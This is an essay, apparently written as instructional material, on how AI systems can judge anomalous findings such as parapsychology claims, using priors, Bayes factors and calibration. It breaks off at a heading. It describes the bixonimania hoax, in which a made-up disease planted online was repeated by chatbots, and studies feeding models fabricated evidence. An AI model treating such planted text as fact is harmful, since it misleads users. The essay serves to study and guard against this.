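# How AI systems should judge anomalous findings that have peer-reviewed support

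## Anomalous findings, peer review and calibrated belief

An anomalous finding is a reported result that, if real, would conflict with well-established science. Parapsychology has the best-documented record of such findings. Its researchers study psi, a term for alleged telepathy (information passing between people without any known sensory channel), clairvoyance (perceiving objects out of reach of the senses), precognition (knowing a future event that nobody could have inferred) and psychokinesis (influencing physical things by thought). They have run experiments for about a century and published many of them in peer-reviewed journals, which accept papers only after other researchers have critiqued them. Most academic psychologists remain unconvinced. People now ask language models about such claims, and a model that answers has to judge how likely they are to be true.

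Suppose a user asks a model whether anyone has shown telepathy in the laboratory. A quick search can turn up two papers. Sheldrake, Stedall and Tressoldi (2025), in *Telecommunication Telepathy*, pooled 26 experiments in which people guessed who was phoning, emailing or texting them before they looked. The guesses beat chance by a margin that luck alone would almost never produce. Stedall and Tressoldi (2025), in *Who is calling?*, ran a new test of the same kind. A computer picked one of two friends at random and asked that friend to think about the participant, who then pressed a key to say which friend was on the line. The 117 participants got 294 of 604 guesses right, fewer than the 302 expected by chance.

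Two of the three people who wrote the favourable paper also ran the failed test. They preregistered it, publicly fixing the hypothesis and analysis before collecting data. The favourable paper marks the failed test with an asterisk in its reference list, which usually means that a study was included in the pooled analysis. A model could therefore cite either paper truthfully, but the two papers would give the user opposite impressions.

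An AI system could also present a subgroup result from the failed experiment as a success. Stedall and Tressoldi asked participants afterwards how they had made their choices. The 75 who described an intuitive approach had scored 55.7%, against 35.4% for the 42 who described a reasoned or random one. But participants had learned after every call whether they were right. Those who had guessed well may have been more likely to credit intuition, which would produce the same gap without telepathy.

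### A short chronology of parapsychology

Joseph Banks Rhine, a botanist by training, arrived at Duke University in 1927 and began experiments on extrasensory perception in the autumn of 1930, according to Duke University Libraries' *Guide to the Parapsychology Laboratory Records, 1893-1984* (2009). Psychical research until then had mostly concerned mediums and survival after death, but Rhine's experiments counted correct guesses. He used a pack of 25 cards, each bearing one of five symbols. Duke University Libraries' *Early Studies in Parapsychology at Duke* describes the basic version, in which a researcher held up a card behind a barrier and the participant tried to name it. Someone guessing at random would be right one time in five on average.

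Rhine's book *Extra-Sensory Perception* appeared in 1934, and in 1937 he and the psychologist William McDougall founded the *Journal of Parapsychology*. Critics attacked the work in the late 1930s, and Rhine and four colleagues responded with another book in 1940. Rhine's laboratory left Duke in 1965. The scientific community never accepted his results (North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources, 2016).

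Charles Honorton, William Braud and Adrian Parker developed the ganzfeld experiment in 1974 and 1975 as a test of telepathy. A receiver under uniform light and noise tries to pick the target, usually from four options, which makes the chance hit rate 25%. Tressoldi and Storm (2024) describe the usual set-up in *Stage 2 Registered Report*. The receiver reclines under red light with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and noise playing through headphones. For 15 to 30 minutes, the receiver describes aloud whatever comes to mind while a sender in a distant room looks at a picture or video clip.

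Honorton and the critic Ray Hyman argued over the early studies in 1985 and published a joint statement a year later. In 1994, Honorton and the social psychologist Daryl Bem published newer, computer-controlled experiments in *Psychological Bulletin*. *Does Psi exist?* (Milton and Wiseman, 1999) reported in the same journal that 30 further studies had failed to confirm their results.

*Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments on precognition with more than 1,000 participants. It appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, one of the leading journals in its field, and the venue mattered as much as the claim. In *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False*, Rabeyron (2020) relates that the paper persuaded very few scientists but made many distrust their own methods, since Bem had used procedures and statistics that social psychologists use every day,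 which suggested that those tools could produce evidence for any claim.

The wider replication crisis followed. In 2015 a large project repeated 100 published psychology studies and succeeded with only 36%, according to *Transparent Psi Project*, an article in the Society for Psychical Research's encyclopedia. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists eight attempts by other teams to replicate Bem's effects between 2011 and 2025, of which seven failed and one had a mixed outcome.

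### From p-values to posterior odds

The p-value is the most common number in these papers and probably the most misread. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), issued by the American Statistical Association, defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of data at least as extreme as those observed. In the telephone tests, the model is pure guessing. The earlier test that Stedall and Tressoldi were repeating had a 57% hit rate in 266 trials, or about 152 hits, where guessing would average 133. Guessers would get 152 or more hits in roughly one of every hundred such experiments, so p = 0.01. In the failed repeat, guessers would get 294 or more hits in 604 trials about three times in four, so p = 0.76.

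A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if chance alone had produced them, so it cannot also measure how likely that assumption is. Neither figure is therefore the probability that telepathy exists or that chance produced the data, and Wasserstein and Lazar firmly reject such readings of p-values.

The p-value also doesn't measure how big the effect is. In a guessing test, the simplest effect size is the hit rate minus the chance rate, which is 7 percentage points in the earlier telephone test. To compare tests with different chance rates, Tressoldi and Storm use a standardised effect size. They take the number of standard deviations by which the hits exceed chance (about 2.3 in the telephone test) and divide it by the square root of the number of trials (16.3), which gives 0.14. With the same effect size, the p-value falls as the number of trials grows, so a 57% hit rate would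 yield a p-value of about 0.10 in 100 trials and less than 0.00001 in 1,000.

A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of many studies into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Pooling the two telephone tests trial by trial gives 446 hits in 870, or 51.3%. Guessing alone would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. *Telecommunication Telepathy* uses a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from study to study and so gives small studies more weight than trial-by-trial pooling does. For these two tests, this model would give an estimate between 51.3% and the unweighted average of 52.9%. If the studies are biased, combining them makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

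To get from data to a degree of belief takes two further quantities. The prior probability is the probability given to a claim before the evidence at hand is counted. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule, in the form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), connects them:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

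Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so a horse at 7 to 5 to win has a probability of 7/12.

Stedall and Tressoldi predicted a hit rate of at least 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. If something lifts the rate to 55%, each hit is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 times as probable as under guessing, and each miss is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 times as probable. The earlier test had 152 hits and 114 misses, so its data favour 55% over guessing by 1.1¹⁵² × 0.9¹¹⁴, or about 12 to 1. The failed test had 294 hits and 310 misses, and the same calculation gives about 1/104, which favours guessing by about 104 to 1.

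Suppose, for illustration, that one reader gives the 55% hypothesis a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. The successful test raises the odds to 12 to 999, a probability of 1.2%. A careless reader would have taken that test's p-value of 0.01 to mean that telepathy was 99% certain. The failed test then lowers the probability to about 1 in 8,700. A second reader who started at 50% would have gone up to 92% and then down to about 10%. The first and second readers used the same Bayes factors, so their disagreement comes entirely from their priors.

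The Bayes factor depends on the effect size the hypothesis assumes. The failed test counts against a hit rate of 51% by only about 1.6 to 1, because 604 trials are too few to distinguish 51% from 50% reliably. The hypothesis also said only that something raises the hit rate, which could be telepathy or a glimpse of the caller's name. A Bayes factor against pure guessing therefore supports a hidden flaw, meaning any undetected non-psi cause of a positive result, as strongly as it supports psi.

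### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

We can't judge a stated probability such as "1.2%" from one answer; we need many stated probabilities, on claims whose truth later became known. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. For example, about one in ten of the claims rated 10% should be true. Discrimination is the ability to rate true claims higher than false ones, whatever the exact probabilities.

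A rater can have either without the other. The Brier score depends on both. It is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. If two of ten anomalous findings are real, a rater who gives each one a 20% probability has two gaps of 0.8 and eight of 0.2. The squared gaps add up to 1.6, which divided by ten gives a score of 0.16.

| Answers to ten claims, two of them true | Brier score | Calibration | Discrimination |
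|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to all | 0.25 | poor | none |
| 20% to all | 0.16 | perfect | none |
| 0% to all | 0.20 | poor | none |
| 90% to the true, 60% to the false | 0.29 | poor | perfect |
| 80% to the true, 5% to the false | 0.01 | good | perfect |

The rater in the fourth row ranks every claim correctly but still scores worse than one who answers 50% every time. The third row is more troubling for this subject, because flat denial beats answering 50%, and its advantage grows as true anomalies get rarer. If one finding in a hundred is real, answering 0% every time scores 0.0100 and answering 1% every time scores 0.0099. The Brier score barely distinguishes flat denial from well-calibrated doubt when nearly all the claims are false, so a test meant to detect closed-mindedness needs a fair number of anomalies that turned out to be real.

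### Credulity and dogmatic dismissal

It is credulous to treat publication as proof. In 2025 the Institute of Noetic Sciences, a Californian organisation that does psi research, published a blog post titled *Telepathy is Real. Explore the Science*, but the post opened with the weaker claim that everyday coincidences "may hint at something more real". A model that has read the headline and a few abstracts can easily repeat the headline's stronger claim.

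Peer review raises the value of a paper, but referees read a manuscript without having watched the experiment, and they cannot see studies that nobody wrote up. Their verdicts also come in degrees. The February 2023 version of Tressoldi and Storm's ganzfeld paper, *Stage 2 Registered Report* (2023), received two approvals with reservations and one refusal. Its headline Bayes factor was 1,909, which fell to 89.5 in the May 2024 version, though the research could fairly be described as "peer-reviewed" at both dates.

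Dogmatic dismissal is a position that no evidence could change. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, it corresponds to a prior of exactly zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any Bayes factor. Some experts seem to hold this position. Bem cites a 1979 survey of 1,100 American college professors in which 34% of the psychologists called psi impossible, compared with 2% of the other professors. Many of those psychologists may have meant only "extremely unlikely", which is a different and defensible view. A prior of one in a trillion is harsh, but a Bayes factor of a trillion would bring it to even odds. Bem grants that the lack of any explanatory theory justifies demanding extraordinary evidence. He objects only to rejecting all evidence in advance, and he is right about that whether or not his nine experiments are convincing.

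Believers can be dogmatic too. Rabeyron, who is sympathetic to psi research, suggests that psi effects tend to fade when researchers repeat the same experiment. If failed replications are as likely under psi as under chance, a failed replication has a Bayes factor of 1 and doesn't change the odds. Someone who accepts the early successes as evidence but excuses the later failures this way can only become more confident in psi.

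A practical check for both credulity and dogmatism is to ask the model or person what result would change their answer, and by roughly how much. A credulous answerer has trouble naming a published positive result that would leave their answer unchanged, and a dogmatic one has trouble naming any result that would change it.

### Who has to judge, and in what order

An assistant answering a question has the least room to research and write. It may be able to run one search at most, and its reader may want only a few sentences. It needs to give a defensible probability and explain honestly why the papers disagree.

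A research agent reviewing literature can open every paper and recompute the numbers, so it can make bigger mistakes. If it counted *Telecommunication Telepathy* and *Who is calling?* as independent evidence, it would probably count the same 604 trials twice. If it collected both versions of the ganzfeld paper, it could easily enter the same experiments twice.

Developers and testers have no answer key for a model's estimates about anomalous findings. If a model puts the probability that telepathy is real at 2%, they can't mark that number right or wrong as they would the answer to a sum. They can check the steps that led to it, or try the model on old anomalies that science has since settled.

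The steps are much the same for all of them, and the order matters because each one uses the result of those before it:

1. State the claim precisely enough to be true or false, and gather the studies on both sides.
2. Choose a prior probability, before the results can influence it.
3. Work out how strongly a single experiment favours the claim over chance.
4. Allow for the file drawer, the studies that researchers carried out but never published, usually because they found nothing.
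5. Allow for flexible analysis, honest error and fraud.
6. Weigh the preregistered replications, above all those that believers and sceptics designed together.
7. Combine everything into one probability, without counting any evidence twice.
8. Try the same rule on other anomalies, including some that proved real.
9. Tell the person who asked, in words that match the number.
10. Test whether the model does all this reliably, and train it where it does not.

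## Stating the claim and gathering its literature

The question of whether ganzfeld experiments have shown telepathy contains at least four claims, although a user who asks it seems to want one probability. A person can accept the first two claims without believing the last.

| Claim about the ganzfeld | What would settle it | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers have published positive results | Opening the journals | Practically certain |
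| The average published hit rate beats 25% by more than luck allows | Pooling the published studies | Very likely |
| A new preregistered test would beat chance | Running one | Disputed |
| Psi causes the extra hits | Ruling out the hidden flaws | Much lower |

Honorton and Bem's 1994 paper is enough to establish that positive results exist. Tressoldi and Storm's pooled analysis gives the published average, with a Bayes factor of 89.5. A sceptic can accept that this average was calculated correctly and still doubt telepathy, because leaving failed studies unpublished would raise the average even if telepathy didn't exist.

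To estimate the probability that a new test will succeed, a forecaster needs to know details such as how many trials it will have and what will count as success. With 100 trials and the usual 5% threshold, the receivers would need at least 33 hits to succeed, while guessing would average 25.

Success in such a test is also more probable than psi, because psi is only one way to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives psi a 2% probability and a hidden flaw that would survive preregistration 10%. Either one would produce a success 80% of the time, and luck would produce one 5% of the time if neither were present. The probability of success is then 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.88 × 0.05, or 14%. If the test succeeded, the probability of psi would rise to only about 11%, and the hidden flaw would be the most likely explanation at 57%.

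Even "psi" is vaguer than it looks here, because the standard experiment can't tell telepathy from clairvoyance.

### What peer review adds

Referees can catch unclear methods, wrong statistics and conclusions that go beyond the data. A ganzfeld paper that has passed peer review is also more likely than a blog post to describe an experiment that really took place. But referees can seldom check the results themselves.

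SCORE, a research programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, measured how well published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the results. Data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. When researchers repeated the original analysis for 143 papers, they got approximately the reported result for 74% and exactly that result for 54%. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts per paper analysed the data in their own way, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion.

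The hardest test was to collect new evidence. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance. The typical replication was large enough to have a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the originally reported size.

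By the most common criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49.3% of the papers replicated. The median effect size, measured as a correlation coefficient, fell from r = 0.25 to r = 0.10. The square of r gives the share of the variation that the effect accounts for, so the typical effect fell from about 6% of the variation to about 1%. The replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 different criteria.

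These were ordinary claims from fields such as economics, education and psychology, so nobody should give a ganzfeld paper a 49% chance of replicating. The rate depends on how many of the tested claims were true to begin with. Suppose replications detect nine in ten real effects, and 2.5% of false claims succeed by luck. A success rate of 49% then implies that about 53% of the claims were real. In a null field, where the effect doesn't exist, sound replications would succeed only 2.5% of the time. (The model is crude. In SCORE, 9.7% of the papers gave a significant result with the opposite pattern, which is more than luck should produce.)

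The shrinkage may apply to anomalous findings better than the success rate does, since journals that prefer positive results inflate effects in any field. SCORE's two medians differ by 0.15. The earlier telephone test had an effect size of 0.14 on a roughly comparable scale, so a drop of 0.15 would eliminate its effect.

Tyner and colleagues also warn that an original study and its replication can share a design fault and so produce the same misleading result. A successful replication is therefore much stronger evidence that a new test would succeed than it is for any claim about the cause.

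### How a search becomes one-sided

Suppose a research agent searches for "ganzfeld telepathy meta-analysis". The results will tilt toward work by psi researchers, who use these words most. Parapsychology has its own journals, and many of their referees probably work in the field. Proponents also write most of the reviews. Tressoldi, for example, co-wrote both the ganzfeld analysis and the one on telephone telepathy.

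Critics of a claim often publish in different places from its supporters and use different terms. Milton and Wiseman's negative review appeared in a general psychology journal, and an atlas of psychology's replication problems has an entry on the failed replications of Bem's experiments. An agent would find more of this work by searching for "replication", "publication bias" or "sensory leakage", or for the names of known critics.

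A search can also be biased against the claim. An agent that searches only for "telepathy debunked" will find dismissals that may never discuss the data. Proponents' reviews are worth reading even for someone who rejects their conclusions, because they tend to have the most complete lists of experiments.

Searches also go wrong when an agent counts something as a finding that isn't one. The clearest recent example is an invented disease.

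### The bixonimania hoax

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. She and her team made up bixonimania, a condition of sore eyes and darkened eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review.

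Anyone who read the preprints could have spotted the joke. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", his university doesn't exist, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Osmanovic Thunström recalls in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the methods section described the whole paper as made up.

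Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Osmanovic Thunström found that a chatbot given only symptoms would first suggest conjunctivitis or allergies, and would suggest bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

She attributes the result mainly to the web text that developers use to train their models. But the first preprint didn't go online until 26 April 2024, about six weeks after the first blog post, and developers usually need months to turn new web text into a finished model. The April answers therefore probably came from live web searches, and some of the chatbots may have retrieved only the blogs.

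The hoax then entered a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. One sentence of its discussion called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited one of the preprints. The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editors lost confidence in the work because it contained three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision.

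The case shows that a chatbot can treat a text as medical knowledge because it looks like a paper, even when the text contains signs that it is fake. It also shows that a citation in a peer-reviewed journal may mean only that someone copied a reference. It doesn't show how often chatbots make this mistake, since it concerns a single invented term and nobody has published a count of right and wrong answers.

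We can't learn much about real experimental literatures from the bixonimania hoax either. Almost everything online about bixonimania came from the hoaxers, so a model that searched for the word found no opposing view. The ganzfeld telepathy experiments had real participants and were run in several laboratories, and critics have published objections to them for decades. A model that fell for bixonimania might judge the evidence for telepathy quite well, and the hoax is no evidence that psi researchers invent their data.

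### Retracted papers

A retracted paper is harder to spot than a joke paper because its text usually stays the same. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated that one public collection of scientific papers used to train language models contains about 12,200 retracted ones. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. These figures are based on readings by a single AI model, with little human checking.

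Models seem to have learned about few of the retractions they could have. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. The models described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. When given the full texts of sound papers, the models wrongly described them as retracted in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers. A model's answer that a paper has not been retracted is therefore very weak evidence. An answer that it has been retracted is worth checking, although the reasons given are often wrong.

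Chatbots' answers also include content from retracted papers. The University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors* describes an earlier study in which researchers took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. It answered positively two thirds of the time. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 53 times and DeepSeek once. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question, so its worse score may partly reflect better searching.

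Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers in the summer of 2025. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. The three tools made for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not do so for any paper. Some chatbots hedge instead of checking. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports an experiment in which chatbots at first sorted papers into retracted and not retracted, but three months later called some "worth double-checking", which the researchers considered useless in practice.

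All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models that check a database may do much better. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that would reward them for it:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all papers cited as support)

A review that cites 40 papers in support, two of them retracted but not flagged, would still score 0.95, even though its conclusion might depend on those two.

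The lack of a retraction is weak evidence that an anomalous finding is correct. Journals retract papers for misconduct or serious error, and a failed replication is normally neither. Bem's 2011 paper, for example, has not been retracted despite the failed replications.

### When a document contradicts what the model learned

A model reading a paper on telepathy has to weigh the text against what it learned in training, because always following the text would make it credulous and always following its training would make it dogmatic. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found that the choice between the two lies along a single direction in a model's internal activity, and that they could push a model towards the text or its training by adjusting that direction. They didn't set out to find the right balance for implausible claims.

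The experiment closest to the telepathy case comes from medicine. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 clinical questions and the real trials that answered them, and replaced the treatment in both with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison. Without the trials, the nine models they tested often answered that they were uncertain. When given the altered trials, the models mostly accepted the results, even for poisons. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped only a little. Even with it, each model's rate of "uncertain" answers was, on average, less than 13 percentage points higher than for the real treatments.

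Some of this behaviour is defensible. The questions began with "Given these studies", so a model that answers "higher" may be correctly describing what the studies reported. But it should also assess whether the reported effect is likely to be real. A good answer about the ganzfeld can likewise report that the published hit rate beats chance and still give psi a low probability.

Fabricated evidence also works on stronger models. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 at first rejected 95% of the false claims in the hardest group. It rejected 39% after one round of fabricated evidence and 25% after five. But plausibility has some influence. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models followed a less plausible passage less often when the task called only for what they already knew.

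Repetition may be the greater danger in a literature search. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts about fictional people and places. The models tended to favor information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media users, but the researchers could reverse that preference just by repeating the less credible source's claim. A search on telepathy can easily return a meta-analysis, a press release, three blog posts and an encyclopedia entry that all rest on the same experiments.

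Models are much better at choosing between versions of a text when the versions are labelled. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of passages from European Union law and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When each passage had a date and a note of whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. The labels practically gave the answer, but the result still suggests that an agent should record the date and status of every paper before comparing them.

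The existence of a document also has a Bayes factor. For the bixonimania papers it was close to 1, because anyone can post a preprint about an imaginary disease. A preregistered experiment with public data deserves more weight because it would be harder to produce if the effect didn't exist.

### A checklist for the search

1. Write down the exact claim, and whether it concerns the published record, a future test or the cause.
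2. Search with the proponents' terms and then with the critics'.
3. Find the latest review from each side and compare their lists of experiments.
4. Open every paper that the conclusion depends on, and read its methods and acknowledgements as well as its abstract.
5. Record each paper's date and status (preprint, peer-reviewed, corrected or retracted), and check retractions in a live database such as Retraction Watch's.
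6. Group the documents by experiment, so that ten pages about one data set count once.
7. Look for registered studies whose results never appeared.

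## Choosing a starting probability

After writing down the claim and collecting the studies, an AI system should decide how probable the claim was before any of those studies. In the telephone example, two readers saw the same tests and reached very different conclusions only because they started from different priors. Much of the argument over psi is about this starting number. Philosophers had the same argument about miracles long before the first telepathy experiments.

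### Hume, Price and extraordinary evidence

David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself. If someone told him that a dead man had been restored to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that the witness was lying or mistaken, or that it had happened, and would "always reject the greater miracle". Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume’s ‘Of Miracles’*, credits him with spotting what we now call the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a report by how reliable its source is while ignoring how rare the reported event is. Millican's example is a genetic test for a condition that affects one person in a million. If the test is right 99.9% of the time, then among a million people it will flag the one who has the condition and about 1,000 who don't, so someone who tests positive has only about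 a 1 in 1,000 chance of having it.

Richard Price, the clergyman who published Bayes' theorem after Bayes died, replied that an event's improbability doesn't make witnesses any less truthful. He held that if a witness is wrong one time in ten, the witness's report makes any event 90% probable, however unlikely it was beforehand. Millican notes that Price seems to confuse how often a witness reports truly with how likely a given report is to be true. If such a witness can only say yes or no, a "yes" multiplies the odds of a one-in-a-million event by 9, which leaves its probability at about 1 in 111,000.

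Price's view does work for lotteries. We believe a newspaper that prints the winning number of a million-ticket lottery, even though misprints are far more common than one in a million. Suppose the newspaper gets one number in 1,000 wrong. A misprint could have produced any of the other 999,999 numbers, so the chance of this particular misprint is about one in a billion. The Bayes factor is then about a billion, and the printed number is 99.9% likely to be right. The Bayes factor depends on the probability of this exact report if it were false, which can be far lower than the source's general error rate.

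A psi experiment is more like the genetic test than the lottery. It either beats chance or doesn't, and the common mistakes, such as publishing only the successes, mostly push towards a false positive. Hume's comparison therefore fits it well.

The modern version is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a maxim that the psychologist Steven Pinker traces from Hume through Laplace to Carl Sagan. In odds form it has an exact meaning. If the prior probability is p, bringing the claim to even odds takes a Bayes factor of

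(1 − p) / p

and bringing it to 95% takes 19 times as much. A thousand papers can fall short of that, and one very good experiment could in principle reach it. Ordinary claims follow the same rule and need less evidence only because they start higher.

### The exchange over Bem's experiments

*Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* (Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues, 2011) was a reply to Bem's nine precognition experiments, published in the same journal. Wagenmakers and colleagues argued for a low starting probability because nobody has a mechanistic theory of precognition or has found an organ for it, and natural selection should have made such a useful ability common. They also cited the fact that casinos still make money, as evidence that gamblers can't foresee results. "For illustrative purposes" they set the probability of precognition at 10⁻²⁰, then imagined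 a flawless experiment with data 19 times more probable if precognition exists than if it doesn't. That raised the probability to 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹.

In "Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data," Wagenmakers and his colleagues gave precognition a starting probability of 10⁻²⁰, but they said they weren't trying to measure their own belief. Their statistical reanalysis of Bem's data doesn't use that number, so disliking it is no reason to reject the reanalysis.

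Bem, Utts and Johnson (2011), in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, answered with their own analysis, which gave a combined Bayes factor of 13,669 in favour of psi. They also calculated that a sceptic would need a prior for psi of 10⁻⁸ or lower to stay about 95% sure that it doesn't exist. The 10⁻⁸ figure comes from a different calculation, which counted only effects in the predicted direction and implies a Bayes factor of about 5 million. With a Bayes factor of 13,669, a prior of about 4 in a million would be low enough.

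| Prior probability | Bayes factor needed for even odds | Flawless 19-to-1 experiments needed | Probability after a Bayes factor of 13,669 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 2 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 3 | 93% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 5 | 1.3% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million | 7 | 0.014% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 16 | about 10⁻¹⁴ % |

Sixteen successful experiments could overcome a prior of 10⁻²⁰ only if they were flawless and independent. If there is even one chance in a million that all sixteen share a hidden flaw, the flaw starts out 10¹⁴ times more probable than psi, and it would make the successes just as likely. Wagenmakers (2023) was one of the sceptics consulted on the design of a large replication of Bem's first experiment. The replication failed, but in *The Psi of Eros* he wonders whether a success would have changed his mind, and suspects that he would still have thought a flawed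 protocol much more likely than psi.

A prior as small as 10⁻²⁰ is also hard to justify. Winning a one-in-a-million lottery three times in a row is a hundred times more probable, and few people can reason about anything with so small a chance of error. Suppose a sceptic grants one chance in 10,000 that the case against psi contains a serious mistake, and would give psi a 1% chance of being real if it did. The sceptic's prior for psi is then at least 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million, however strong the rest of the case is.

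### Cardeña against Reber and Alcock

In 2018 the psychologist Etzel Cardeña reviewed the evidence for psi in *American Psychologist*, the flagship journal of the American Psychological Association. His review covered over 750 studies, according to *The Psychologist*. He concluded that the evidence is "comparable to that for established phenomena in psychology and other disciplines", as quoted by Lund University, where he works.

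The same journal then accepted a reply from two other psychologists, Arthur Reber and James Alcock, who summarised their case in a magazine article, *Why Parapsychological Claims Cannot Be True* (2019). They hadn't examined the data, and Williams (2019), in *Should We Accept Arguments from Skeptics to Ignore the Psi Data?*, quotes their reason: "The data are irrelevant." They argued that pigs cannot fly, so any data showing that pigs fly must come from bad methods, bad analysis or fraud. They held that psi lacks a causal mechanism and would violate the direction of time, thermodynamics and the inverse square law, by which a force weakens with the square of the distance.

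Cardeña's comparison supports less than it seems to, because two claims with equally good evidence end up equally probable only if they started out equally probable. Published psychology is also an undemanding standard, since about half of the social and behavioural science papers in SCORE failed to replicate. But Cardeña (2019), in *The Data Are Irrelevant*, is right on a narrower point: critics can't declare that a century of research has produced no evidence while refusing to look at it.

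Reber and Alcock's position amounts to a prior of exactly zero, which no experimental result can change. Someone who holds it therefore can't treat even the failed replications as evidence against psi. In *When Will Survival Researchers Move Past Defending the Indefensible?* (2022), a post on The Secular Frontier, a critic of paranormal research concedes that "psi is impossible" is an easy claim to refute and distinguishes it from the claim that psi is highly improbable.

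The physicist Sean Carroll defends the second claim. Williams quotes him comparing the likelihood of sloppy research with that of a violation of quantum field theory that no physics experiment has ever noticed, and calling it "not really a close call". This is the same comparison Hume made, and it leaves room for evidence. Carroll adds that life is too short to look into every such claim. That is reasonable for a physicist, but it doesn't help a model whose user has asked about the data.

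### What conflict with physics can establish

Physicists have tested the particles and forces that make up everyday matter in great detail, and Carroll argues that their experiments would already have detected any further force strong enough to bend a spoon. The same reasoning would apply to a force that changes what happens in a brain. Brian Josephson, a Nobel laureate in physics, replied in a 2022 exchange with Pinker that scientists have often thought they understood something completely and then had to change their models. Pinker answered that a low prior requires only a conflict with the laws as we now know them.

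The philosopher Stephen Braude tries to avoid the conflict by arguing, in a 2019 editorial in the Journal of Scientific Exploration, that mental phenomena lie outside the domain of physics. But in a ganzfeld hit, a receiver chooses a picture, which involves nerve cells firing and muscles moving. If telepathy changed the choice, something must have made the nerve cells fire differently, and that is a physical event.

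Reber and Alcock's four objections differ in strength:

- **Mechanism.** Newton's theory of gravity had no mechanism for over two centuries, but it made exact predictions. Psi has neither, and even Rabeyron agrees that no physical or biological model explains it.
- **The direction of time.** This counts against precognition and hardly at all against telepathy. Franklin, Baumgart and Schooler (2014), in *Future directions in precognition research*, point out that most fundamental physics works the same in both time directions, but they acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated sending information into the past.
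- **Thermodynamics.** Williams complains that they never explain how psychokinesis would break its laws.
- **Distance.** The inverse square law applies to influences that spread out evenly. A phone call from another continent is as loud as one from next door.

Proponents often cite quantum entanglement, a link between particles that doesn't weaken with distance. Williams concedes that, as most physicists understand it, entanglement can't transmit information. He suggests that telepathy might need only a correlation between two minds. But a receiver who can reliably pick out a picture that a computer chose at random has received information about it.

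Psi would require new physics, and physicists have found nothing in the places where it should appear. That justifies a low prior but doesn't supply a number, which depends on how likely it is that this argument has a gap. Hume discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe that water freezes. The prince reasoned well from his experience, but it didn't include a cold climate.

### Casinos and markets

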